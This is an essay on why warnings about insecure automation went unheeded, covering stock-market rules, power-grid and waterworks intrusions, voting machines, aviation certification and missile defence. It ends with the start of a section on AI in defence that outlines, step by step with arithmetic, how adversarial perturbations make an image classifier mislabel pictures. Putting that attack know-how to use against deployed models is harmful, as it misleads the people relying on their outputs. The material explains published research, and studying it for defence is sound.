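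In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 611, which had helped to automate the share markets. It blamed the 2005 rules for higher costs, greater complexity and fragmented trading (SEC, 2026). The National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains one cause of the fragmentation. A new exchange with hardly any customers can publish a protected price, and other firms then have to connect to it and pay for its data. Each connection is also another system that can fail. In October, Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) reported that a senior SEC official expected the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027.

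Abolishing it would remove one reason to automate but not bring back the old trading floor. In 2009, investors were already making 22.1 million trades a day in New York-listed shares alone, or more than 900 a second over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

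## 1996 to 2026: Power and water systems go online

Computers that run power grids and waterworks control physical equipment, so a fault or false command can stop a pump or wreck a generator. For decades most of these computers had no outside connection. In the 1990s utilities began linking them to office networks, telephone lines and the internet, even as a presidential commission warned of the risk.

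### What an industrial control system does

According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, industrial control systems regulate current and voltage in the power industry, and water levels, pressure and purification chemicals in water treatment. In a simple waterworks, the process looks like this:

1. A sensor in a storage tank measures the water level.
2. A small computer near the pump, called a controller, compares the level with limits that engineers have set. It then starts or stops the pump.
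3. The controller sends its readings to a control centre, which may be many miles away.
4. An operator there watches many sites at once and can send back commands, such as an order to start the pump.

The software for the last two steps is called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Typical users include water utilities and oil pipeline operators, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

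Many controllers carry out any command they receive. In Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that much equipment still uses, a command contains little more than a device's address, an action and a value, with nothing to prove who sent it. This was sensible at an isolated site, where anyone who could get to the wires could usually turn the valve by hand. But utilities keep equipment for decades, and many of these controllers were still in use by the time outsiders could reach them. Newer protocols allow equipment to check the sender, but only if the devices at both ends support it.

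### Why utilities connected them

Remote operation saves a great deal of labour. Suppose a utility keeps one person on duty around the clock at each of 30 substations, the sites where power lines meet and voltages change. With 40-hour weeks, it needs:

30 × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 126 employees

A single control room with two people on duty needs about nine.

Competition gave utilities another reason to connect. As the United States opened its gas and electricity industries to competition, the number of companies marketing energy rose from eight in 1992 to more than 250 in 1996, according to *Critical Foundations* (1997), the report of the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection. *Critical Foundations* also found that energy companies were linking their control systems to their business systems to cut costs. Regulators required utilities to publish technical information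 so that competitors could use the grid, and the commission worried that this information could also help attackers.

### The commission's warning

President Clinton set up the commission in July 1996, and it reported in October 1997. It called SCADA systems some of the most attractive targets for disgruntled insiders and saboteurs. The systems ran on off-the-shelf commercial products, were connected to other company networks, and used telephone modems whose protections an intruder could bypass. An intruder might change the data that operators relied on or the programs that ran critical equipment.

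The commission also found that many industry officials knew connecting to the internet created serious vulnerabilities, but most companies were doing it anyway. Security staff, at companies that had any, spent much of their time on viruses in business computers.

This warning named a type of system and explained how intruders might get in. But the commission found no evidence of an imminent attack that could cripple the country, and thought physical attacks were probably still the greater worry. Industry security directors estimated that insiders caused 75 to 80 per cent of their incidents. A manager who read this could reasonably have put locks and staff checks first.

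The commission's remedies relied mostly on cooperation between companies and government. It doubted that the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the power industry's reliability body, could enforce its rules, because membership was voluntary.

### The alarms that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the beginning to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio:

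| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls, and its operators do not notice |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that briefly switched off. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it, and its operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The computer running the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 to 15:41 | Three major lines touch overgrown trees and switch off |
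| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| Shortly after 16:00 | The blackout begins |

The backup failed because the alarm program was already stalled when the backup took it over. Computer staff restarted the main machine at 15:08 and thought they had fixed it, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the bug was in a program of about four million lines.

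Overgrown trees, rather than the alarm program, knocked out the three lines. None of the lines was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44 per cent. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) held people and organisations responsible, including those who had let the trees grow. FirstEnergy's system was still collecting accurate data, which its operators could have checked screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed. Instead, they assumed for 88 minutes that no alarm meant no trouble, and lost time they could have used to reduce the load on the remaining lines.

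The task force's interim report found no evidence of sabotage, according to IT World Canada. The alarm program had failed before, though not in this way, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the whole system.

The task force's most urgent recommendation was to make reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005. Although no attacker had caused the blackout, it led to the first binding cybersecurity standards for the grid, which federal regulators approved in 2008.

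### The Aurora test

In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, tested whether commands alone could damage heavy machinery. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL Cyber Security Research* says the laboratory had a test bed of working models at or near full size. Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack* says the test, known as Aurora, targeted a real 27-ton diesel generator. Commands sent through its control equipment destroyed the generator.

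A company can restore lost data from a copy, but replacing a large generator or transformer can take many months. An attack that breaks equipment could therefore cause a much longer outage than one that only switches it off.

The researchers already controlled the equipment, so the test did not show that an outsider could reach a working power station. ITPro Today's *Can Your Generator Be Hacked?* (2007) called CNN's coverage rather alarmist and said government laboratories had been studying the problem for years. But the test turned a theoretical danger into a specific, known vulnerability before any public loss.

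Even so, repair was slow. Control Engineering reports that the test's organisers found the weakness could be difficult to mitigate. Thirteen years later, an engineer complained in a Control Global blog post, *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020), that engineering and network staff were still not working together on it. The post is an advocate's account and cannot establish how many utilities had installed protection.

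### Ukraine loses power and switches it back on by hand

On 23 December 2015 attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour of one another and switched off substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency. The attackers also erased software and disabled equipment that the companies needed to restore power remotely. The US government blamed Russia in a 2021 update to the alert.

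The American investigators relied on interviews and could not independently examine the technical evidence. Analysts from SANS, a security training institute, saw some of it and confirmed the attack. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) calls the outages the first publicly acknowledged to result from a cyber attack. It also rates their effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because they affected a small share of customers for a few hours. Even assuming four people per customer, the attack cut off less than 2 per cent as many people as the blackout of 2003.

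The outages were short because crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. Behr and Sobczak (2016) report in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and that power was back within six hours. Ukrainian crews had plenty of practice because equipment failures often caused blackouts. But manual switching did not restore normal operations, and the distributors were still working under constraints two months later.

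In December 2016 another attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour, and crews again restored power by hand.

### Whether other utilities could do the same

Several specialists doubted that American utilities would recover as quickly. Michael Assante, who had investigated the Ukrainian attack and was once chief security officer of a large American utility, said heavier automation would make the American grid harder to restore completely. Miller Politics' *Cyberattacks Raise Alarm for U.S. Power Grid*, which reproduces a press report, also quotes a consultant who advised people to "think six months and not six hours". Robert M. Lee, head of the security company Dragos, told The Christian Science Monitor that the country could not easily recover from an attack affecting more than one region.

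All three worked in the security business, and none said how many utilities had lost their manual controls. American utilities also have large crews who rebuild lines after hurricanes, and agreements to lend them to one another. Six months therefore looks too pessimistic for an attack that only opens switches, though it is more plausible for one that destroys equipment. After a storm, though, the crews usually have a working control room to direct them, which they might not have after an attack.

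Senator Angus King of Maine proposed a law to encourage manual and other non-digital controls. Congress passed a version in December 2019 that set up a pilot programme to study such defences but did not require utilities to install them. The binding standards require the main grid control centres to have a backup, but a second control room cannot help much if neither room can communicate with the substations.

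Waterworks provide more recent evidence, because several have had to switch to manual operation.

### Default passwords at waterworks

In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into controllers at American waterworks. The controllers were connected to the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password or no password. American agencies later counted at least 75 compromised devices, 34 of them in American water and wastewater systems. The hackers targeted an Israeli brand of controller and made its screens display an anti-Israel message.

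The known effects of this campaign and some later incidents were small:

| Place | Date | Effect | How operators coped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania | November 2023 | A controller that regulated pressure at a pumping station stopped working | They ran the station by hand, and the supply continued |
| County Mayo, Ireland | December 2023 | About 180 homes lost water after an attack on the same brand of controller | The supply returned after two days |
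| Muleshoe, Texas | January 2024 | A water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes | They disconnected the system and worked by hand |
| Arkansas City, Kansas | September 2024 | None on the water supply | The treatment plant switched to manual operation |

The three American towns still had a usable fallback, but they are poor evidence about large cities, because a few employees can look after a small town's pumps but not hundreds of sites at once. The Irish case shows that even a very small system can lose its supply for days.

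Default passwords had long been a known weakness, and changing one costs almost nothing. But many small waterworks have no security staff and rely on a contractor who installed the controller years ago. Local governments own most of the larger American water systems, so a public body often chose the computers itself, unlike in the stock market.

### Intruders who waited

In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had broken into companies in communications, energy, transport and water, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because their behaviour did not fit ordinary spying. China denied responsibility.

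Most of the reported access was to office networks, from which the hackers could try to reach the control systems. No blackout or loss of water followed. In March 2025 Dragos described one victim, a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies electricity and water. The intruders had been in its network for more than 300 days.

Later attacks in Europe did reach physical equipment. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water flowed out for about four hours without injuring anyone. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

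On 29 December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They damaged control equipment, and operators lost remote contact with the farms. Poland's computer emergency team reported in January 2026 that the farms had kept generating power and the heat had stayed on. It also found default passwords on some equipment, two years after the intrusions at American waterworks had publicised that weakness.

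The largest European power failure of these years happened on 28 April 2025, when almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the grid's voltage went out of control. Investigators found no sign of a cyber attack.

### Binding rules for electricity, weaker ones for water

American law treats the two services very differently:

| | Electricity | Drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Follow detailed security standards for the high-voltage grid | Assess risks, including those to computers, and write an emergency plan |
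| Who checks | NERC and its regional bodies audit utilities | Utilities certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done the work |
| Penalty | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation | The EPA can act against a utility that fails to assess or plan, but there are no detailed security standards to enforce |
| Main gap | Most local distribution | Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer |

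The electricity standards have had some force. In 2019 NERC fined one company, which the press identified as Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations. In June 2025 federal regulators approved a new standard that requires operators of the more important grid sites to watch for intruders inside their control networks as well as at the boundary. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Experts* reported after the Ukrainian attack that the standards exempted small distributors like the ones the hackers had hit.

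In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from water industry associations. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and that small towns could not afford to comply. A federal court suspended the requirement, and the EPA withdrew it in October 2023, about six weeks before the intrusion at Aliquippa.

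An inspector might well have noticed a default password at Aliquippa, but few states could have inspected many plants by then. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the basic duties to assess and plan. Some had never changed their default passwords. That November the EPA's inspector general reported that an external scan of 1,062 water systems had found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which together served about 27 million people.

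## Why warnings rarely stopped adoption, and where they did

Many waterworks left default passwords unchanged for years, although changing them would have cost almost nothing. NORAD's computers would have taken years and a great deal of money to replace. The same cause is unlikely to explain both cases. Writers on security have offered four main explanations for why warnings go unheeded: the people who could fix a weakness are not the ones it harms, rivals cannot go without the technology, the old method is no longer available, and organisations handle warnings badly.

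### Who pays for a weakness

The computer scientist Ross Anderson drew on his 1993 survey of cash-machine fraud to argue, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively.

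Buyers also find it hard to tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security has the same trouble getting buyers to pay for quality they can't see.

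Independent evaluation can help, but who pays for it matters. The American government did its own Orange Book evaluations and relied on the results. Under the European scheme that followed, and then the international Common Criteria, the manufacturer paid the evaluator and could look for the one who asked the fewest questions. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed Common Criteria cases and found the evaluation unsatisfactory in all of them, though disputed cases are not a representative sample.

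He also calculates why looking for flaws is such unrewarding work for a defender. Suppose a large product has a million bugs, and it takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug a year

A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000 bugs, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which appears to be a slip that understates his point. Some real bugs are easier to find than others, and he accepts that one repair can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs.

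The economic argument fits finance and water well. The Bank of New York lost a few million dollars in 1985, but the Federal Reserve had to lend it $22.6 billion to protect everyone else. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes a study of three large data breaches. In two of them, the companies settled with consumers for less than the researchers' lowest estimate of the actual cost. The argument also fits the failed market for secure computers. Anderson's *Security Economics* (2012) reports that the National Research Council wrote in 1991 about the Defense Department's concern that the security market was not working.

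The idea that people neglect security when others bear the losses does not fit Knight Capital, which bore nearly all of its $460 million loss and still had not connected its trading limit to anything that would enforce it. Nor does it easily fit weapons, since the Defense Department both buys them and suffers if they fail. But governments have one incentive that companies lack, because they can use other people's insecurity. In Anderson's example, an American intelligence agency discovers a flaw in Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and get credit for it.

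### Capability and vulnerability together

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider starts from military competition. Her paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the digital connections that make a force effective also make it vulnerable. CNAS's *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016) illustrates this with the SA-3, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile. With its original analogue radar, the missile had an advertised 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. With a digital radar, the advertised figure was 72 to 99 per cent. A country that kept the old radar could fire two missiles at each target, and if each had an independent chance of success, the combined chance would be:

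1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75 per cent

An air force without the upgrade would need about two missiles where a neighbour with it needed one. These are sellers' figures, but they show why an air force would want the new radar. But an enemy can attack the radar's software and network links, and operators who train only on the digital version may lose the ability to recognise a deception and override it.

Schneider distinguishes digitally enabled forces, which can still fight without their networks, from digitally dependent ones, which cannot. In 2016 she thought that few states, if any, were fully dependent, but that the United States was becoming so. The F-35 fighter, for example, uses a networked maintenance system instead of handwritten logs, and Navy testers broke into that system unnoticed. Without a manual backup, an attack on it could ground the whole fleet.

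Danzig reached a similar conclusion from the design of the technology. Danzig (2014), in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, argues that the features that make digital systems useful are the same ones that make them insecure, an argument he has since extended to AI. The summary in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security* gives several examples:

- Links that help colleagues work together also let intruders in.
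- A database that gathers all the records in one place gives a thief more to steal.
- A machine that readily accepts new instructions can accept an attacker's too.
- A system that lets people act without several layers of approval also removes the people who might have stopped a mistake.

If he is right, some insecurity comes with the benefits no matter how carefully engineers work. He proposes giving up some of the benefits in the few systems on which national security depends, by making those systems simpler and keeping people or non-digital devices involved.

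Rivalry is a good explanation for satellite-guided bombs, which gave an air force a large advantage in bad weather. It also fits the stock exchanges, which competed on speed. But it cannot explain why default passwords were left unchanged, because a pump works just as well with a new password. It also cannot explain why the air force stopped its research on secure computers in the middle of the Cold War, when it had an obvious rival and expected the research to save money.

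Schneider also concluded that dependence gives both sides in a crisis a reason to strike first, because the weaker side wants to disable its enemy's networks and the stronger side wants to act before it loses its own. There is little direct evidence for this. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider now complains that far too much writing about cyber attacks and nuclear war rests on unfounded hypotheses, and notes that scholars who study actual cyber operations have found little sign that they escalate. In her newer account, the danger depends on how a network is built. For instance, a force that sends everything through one command centre has more reason to fear losing that centre and to use its weapons early.

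### The old method disappears

Geer's argument about dependence is better at explaining why governments keep an insecure system than why they bought it. Geer describes a process that feeds on itself:

1. Nobody can measure how much a society depends on computers, because so much of the dependence is indirect, so people underestimate it.
2. Engineers correct the problems they know about, and failures become less frequent.
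3. After a long quiet period, people assume that the system is safe and rely on it more.
4. When a rare failure does come, it affects more people, and fewer of them remember how to manage without the system.

Geer takes an example from aviation, where investigators have studied accidents unusually well. In June 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Geer quotes the journalist William Langewiesche's view that poor flying leads to more automation, which makes pilots fly worse and leads to still more automation. In 2013 *Aviation Week* proposed that crews should fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings by hand every six months.

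Geer adds that manual methods are already paid for, so keeping them is much cheaper than recreating them later. He also values people who refuse to go digital. In ACM Queue he complains that Fidelity, which held his retirement savings, would no longer accept a signed letter. Customers who insist on paper give a company a reason to keep the staff and procedures that everyone might need in an outage.

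Two examples support this argument well. Ukraine's electricity crews restored power by hand, and gunners stopped using Excalibur because they still had ordinary shells. General Caine's complaint that American electronic warfare skills withered during 20 years without a capable opponent fits what Geer says about quiet periods.

On Wall Street, however, the old method failed before the new one replaced it, so keeping the clerks would not have preserved a usable fallback. Geer's argument also does not explain why utilities connected their pumps to the internet when they still had people who could operate them on site.

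### How organisations handle warnings

Many warnings never reached someone who could act on them. The Defense Department classified Ware's report on shared computers and later classified the vulnerabilities it found in fielded weapons, so many engineers who needed these warnings did not see them. Other warnings sounded improbable to some officials, such as those in the 1970s who wanted to see captured spies before they would pay for secure computers.

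The people who received warnings often had good reasons not to want them. A programme manager has to meet a budget and a delivery date. If he delays a weapon to fix a security flaw, his superiors see the delay at once, but an attack may come years after he has changed jobs, or never. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know are second-rate from well-known suppliers, because that makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

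This best explains why nobody made some cheap repairs, as when one weapons programme left 19 of 20 vulnerabilities uncorrected. It also fits Knight, whose staff did not read the 97 emails that reported the error. It does not fit NORAD, where the warning was neither secret nor improbable, and the Joint Chiefs overruled it because they wanted standard equipment.

Hindsight also makes these officials look worse than they were. They received the warnings that later proved correct alongside many that did not, including some from people selling rival products, and they would have bought almost nothing if they had acted on every one.

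The incentives of organisations and their staff best explain why cheap repairs did not happen. Rivalry and the loss of old methods are more convincing explanations where a repair would have meant giving up something valuable. Most of the cases had at least two of these causes, and nobody has tried to measure their relative importance across a representative set of systems.

### When it makes sense to adopt an insecure system

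Adopting an insecure system can also be the right decision. Suppose a system would save an agency an amount *B* each year compared with the old method. Each year there is a probability *p* of a serious failure, which would cost *L*. On average, the agency gains if:

*B* > *p* × *L*

If the system saves $10 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of a $50 million failure, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year and the agency comes out $7.5 million ahead. Now suppose that a repair would reduce the chance to 1 per cent but cost $4 million a year. It would prevent:

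(0.05 − 0.01) × $50 million = $2 million a year

The agency would do better not to repair the weakness, even though it knows about it. If the agency also bears only a fifth of any loss, the repair is worth $400,000 a year to it. It would then turn down a $1 million repair even though society as a whole would gain from it, which illustrates Anderson's argument.

**Rare losses** are harder to deal with, because experience says so little about them. Suppose the possible loss is $5 billion and the agency doesn't know which of these two probabilities is correct:

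| Chance of failure each year | Expected loss each year | Chance of 20 years without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 million | 98% |
| 1% | $50 million | 82% |

With savings of $10 million a year, the agency should adopt the system if the chance is 0.1 per cent and refuse it if the chance is 1 per cent. But 20 years without an incident are likely in either case, so a good record barely helps the agency decide. *Uncertainty in security* (2025), a lecture, goes further and argues that people often lack the information to determine the probabilities or the impacts. The lecture attributes this to vulnerable software, complexity and the fact that some claims about security cannot be disproved.

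**Very large losses** make the average a poor guide. If one failure destroys an organisation, as one nearly destroyed Knight, later gains can't make up for the loss. Geer points out that when extreme events are possible, they determine almost the whole average, so anyone unsure about the extremes is also unsure about the average. People can abuse this reasoning to justify refusing any technology by imagining a large enough disaster.

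**Shared losses** are easy for an individual buyer to miss. Suppose 1,000 utilities each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a $10 million failure. If the failures are independent, about ten utilities fail in a typical year, at a total cost of $100 million, and the others can lend them crews. If all 1,000 have the same flaw, there may be no failures for decades and then 1,000 at once. Nobody has crews to spare, so each failure might cost $50 million. The expected loss becomes:

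0.01 × 1,000 × $50 million = $500 million a year

Each utility still faces the same 1 per cent chance, so it can't tell from its own records that the danger has increased. In 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Buying a popular security product was sensible for each customer, but because so many bought the same one, one mistake could affect all of them.

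### Governments that went back to paper

Elections provide the clearest cases of governments giving up a computer system. By 2006 about 90 per cent of Dutch voters used voting computers, most of them made by Nedap, a Dutch company. That October a campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television that someone with brief access to a machine could replace the chips that held its program. The group also made one play chess, to refute a claim that it could only count votes. Radio emissions from the machines could reveal how a person was voting. The government withdrew one type of machine within weeks, and in 2008 it decided to return to paper ballots.

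In Germany, about two million people voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election. Two voters challenged the use of the machines, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional in March 2009. The court held that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge. It let the result stand because there was no evidence that the machines had miscounted.

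Virginia twice acted on warnings about its voting machines. In April 2015 its election board banned the WINVote after state testers found that the password for the machine's wireless connection was "abcde". In September 2017, weeks after hackers at a conference in Las Vegas had broken into several models of voting machine, the board banned all the remaining paperless touchscreen machines. The election for governor was two months away, and the affected towns and counties switched to paper ballots counted by scanner.

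All of these governments acted without having discovered a stolen election, though only after they had adopted the machines, in the Dutch case for most of the country. It helped that the demonstrations were public and easy to understand, since anyone can see that "abcde" is a bad password. The court and the election board also had the power to reject the machines. Returning to paper was easy because poll workers still knew how to run a paper election, and counting votes a few hours later gave no foreign rival an advantage. Paper has its own drawbacks, including counting errors, and many blind voters need help to mark it.

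### Flight software that has to pass first

Airliners are a more demanding case, because their computers now do work that pilots could not easily take over again. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to send its pilots' main flight commands through digital computers. Guidelines for certifying aircraft software, known as DO-178, had existed since 1982. A government regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, so the manufacturer cannot earn anything from it until then.

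The rules become stricter as the consequences of a failure become worse. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can show this by testing alone, because a single aircraft would have to fly for:

1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 114,000 years

Regulators therefore examine how the engineers developed the software. For the most critical programs, the engineers must trace every requirement to the code and back. They must also show by testing that every condition in each decision can change the result. Airbus added two different types of flight computer, with different processors and separately written programs, and kept a mechanical link to the rudder and the tail. Geer recommends backups of this kind.

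The Boeing 737 MAX shows how certification can fail. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software met its specification, but the specification was dangerous, and the American regulator had left much of the review to Boeing's employees. Even so, aviation is the best evidence that a government can demand proof that software is safe before letting people depend on it, provided that the government can refuse approval and is willing to check the proof itself.

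### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for the US Navy for years, joined a panel that advised the programme on its computers for $1,000 a day. He resigned in June 1985 and set out his reasons in a series of short essays:

- The designers could not know what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, so they could not specify what the software had to do.
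- Nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear attack.
- Programmers normally find many of the serious faults once a system is in use, but this war would be over before they could correct anything.
- A small error in software can have very large effects, so engineers can't build in a safety margin as they do with a bridge.

Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust such a system, so the United States would still need its own missiles to deter an attack. He did not claim that the system would certainly fail.

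The panel he had left disagreed, reporting in December 1985 that the computing was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts that could each operate alone. Supporters also argued that even an imperfect shield would make an attack harder to plan. Dividing the system improves on a single central program, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of testing. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment treated it as a serious possibility that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle.

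The United States never built the shield. The Defense Department ended the initiative in 1993, after spending about $30 billion, and Parnas's warning was only a small part of the reason. The main reasons were that the lasers were not ready, the cost was enormous, a treaty restricted missile defences, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. A far smaller system, designed to stop a few missiles, began operating in 2004 and has hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. In 2025 President Trump ordered a new national shield, later named Golden Dome, which would again include interceptors in space.

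Congress controlled the missile shield's budget, and critics could explain their doubts in public. That was enough to slow the programme until the main reason for it had gone, even though there was no older method to fall back on and no independent regulator that could refuse it.

### The argument that insecurity has mattered little

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko thinks that people who write about insecure computers exaggerate the danger. In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, he imagines a Martian who arrives on Earth and concludes that computer security is in crisis. His essay *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important* (2019) argues that the world is nevertheless doing remarkably well and has suffered none of the giant digital catastrophes that experts predicted. In the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Odlyzko credits a "chewing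 gum and baling wire" approach, by which he means that people adapted methods that already worked in the physical world instead of redesigning their computers.

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that security experts have recommended the same basic measures for decades, and that these would have prevented most of the damaging attacks. He infers that organisations did not take these measures because security was not very important to them. He also sees an advantage in messy software, since intruders who don't fully understand it tend to make mistakes and leave traces.

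Odlyzko said there will "surely be a 'Cyber Pearl Harbor'", but that storms, wars and simple errors can also devastate a country. He would therefore spend more on recovering quickly from any disaster. A good backup, for example, is useful whether a solar storm or a foreign army destroyed the original.

In *Computer-Related Accidental Death* (1994), MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied missile guidance, tried to count everyone killed worldwide in accidents involving computers up to the end of 1992. He arrived at about 1,100 deaths, give or take 1,000. American roads killed about 39,000 people in 1992 alone. Problems in how people and computers worked together accounted for more than 90 per cent of his total. Software errors accounted for only about 3 per cent, or roughly 33 people, 28 of whom died at Dhahran when the Patriot's clock failed.

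These arguments are strong, and much of the history supports them. The financial markets recovered from every failure described so far, and hackers have caused shorter and smaller blackouts than trees have. But there are several good replies.

MacKenzie discussed what he called self-negating prophecies. Engineers who feared that software would kill people took great care with it or kept it out of the most dangerous jobs, so the low number of deaths may show that warnings worked. Airline passengers in 1992, for example, were benefiting from ten years of strict rules for aircraft certification.

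Computers also have more control over the physical world than they did when he was counting. Schneier (2019), in *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, expects automation to make computer security a matter of life and death. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital said that a long wait for a test result during the attack had contributed to a patient's death. This is the kind of harm Schneier had in mind, though one death doesn't establish a trend.

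Deaths are also a poor measure of some losses, such as stolen weapon designs. Decades of peace between the major powers reveal little about how their weapons would perform against each other. Excalibur's weakness, for example, became obvious only when Russia tried to jam it. Odlyzko's argument is therefore more convincing for banks and shops, which criminals attack every day, than for weapons that have never faced a capable enemy.

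### What a record of failures leaves out

Anyone who studies only failures will find plenty of ignored warnings, because almost every large system has had some. Suppose there are 1,000 systems and experts have warned about 900 of them. Twenty systems fail:

| | Systems | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Without a warning | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The systems with warnings were no more likely to fail than the others. An investigator who looked only at the 20 failures might still conclude that the warnings had predicted them, because 90 per cent had followed a warning. Most of the well-known records have this limitation. *Illustrative Risks to the Public* (Neumann, 2015) lists computer problems in defence, aviation, shipping and many other fields, but it cannot show how many systems worked properly.

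The record also leaves out failures. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that most computer failures injure nobody and become public only when they are of general interest. Armed forces conceal successful attacks on their equipment, and companies have often kept quiet about intrusions. The published cases therefore overstate how often ignoring a warning leads to disaster, and they omit many intrusions.

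Surveys that cover a whole group of systems are better evidence than studies that start from a failure. Two examples are the scan of American water systems, which found serious weaknesses in about 9 per cent of them, and GAO's 2018 review of weapons tests. Both counted weaknesses, but we cannot tell from them how many of those weaknesses would ever lead to a loss.

To fill part of this gap, Danzig proposed a system for reporting cyber attacks on American companies, similar to the one that lets pilots report near misses voluntarily. Aviation authorities learn from pilots' reports about dangerous events that ended safely. Danzig's system would record attacks that did little harm as well as those that made the news.

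## 2017 to 2026: AI enters defence with its weaknesses on record

An account of AI in defence can start with warnings instead of failures. Researchers published the main weaknesses of AI systems before the US armed forces adopted them widely, and nobody yet knows how most of these systems would perform against a capable enemy.

Most modern AI uses machine learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until it answers correctly on a large set of examples. Nobody can read the weights the way a reviewer reads ordinary code, so engineers judge a model mostly by testing it.

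### Altered images

In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make an image-recognition model mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained why such small changes work. In outline, the attack goes like this:

1. The attacker takes a picture that the model labels correctly.
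2. For each number in the picture, he calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the correct label less likely.
3. He moves every number a tiny step in the harmful direction.
4. Each step hardly matters, but the model adds up the effects of all of them.

Suppose a model simply multiplied each number by a weight and added the results. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight has a size of 0.01, and the attacker changes every number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, he can shift the total by:

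150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

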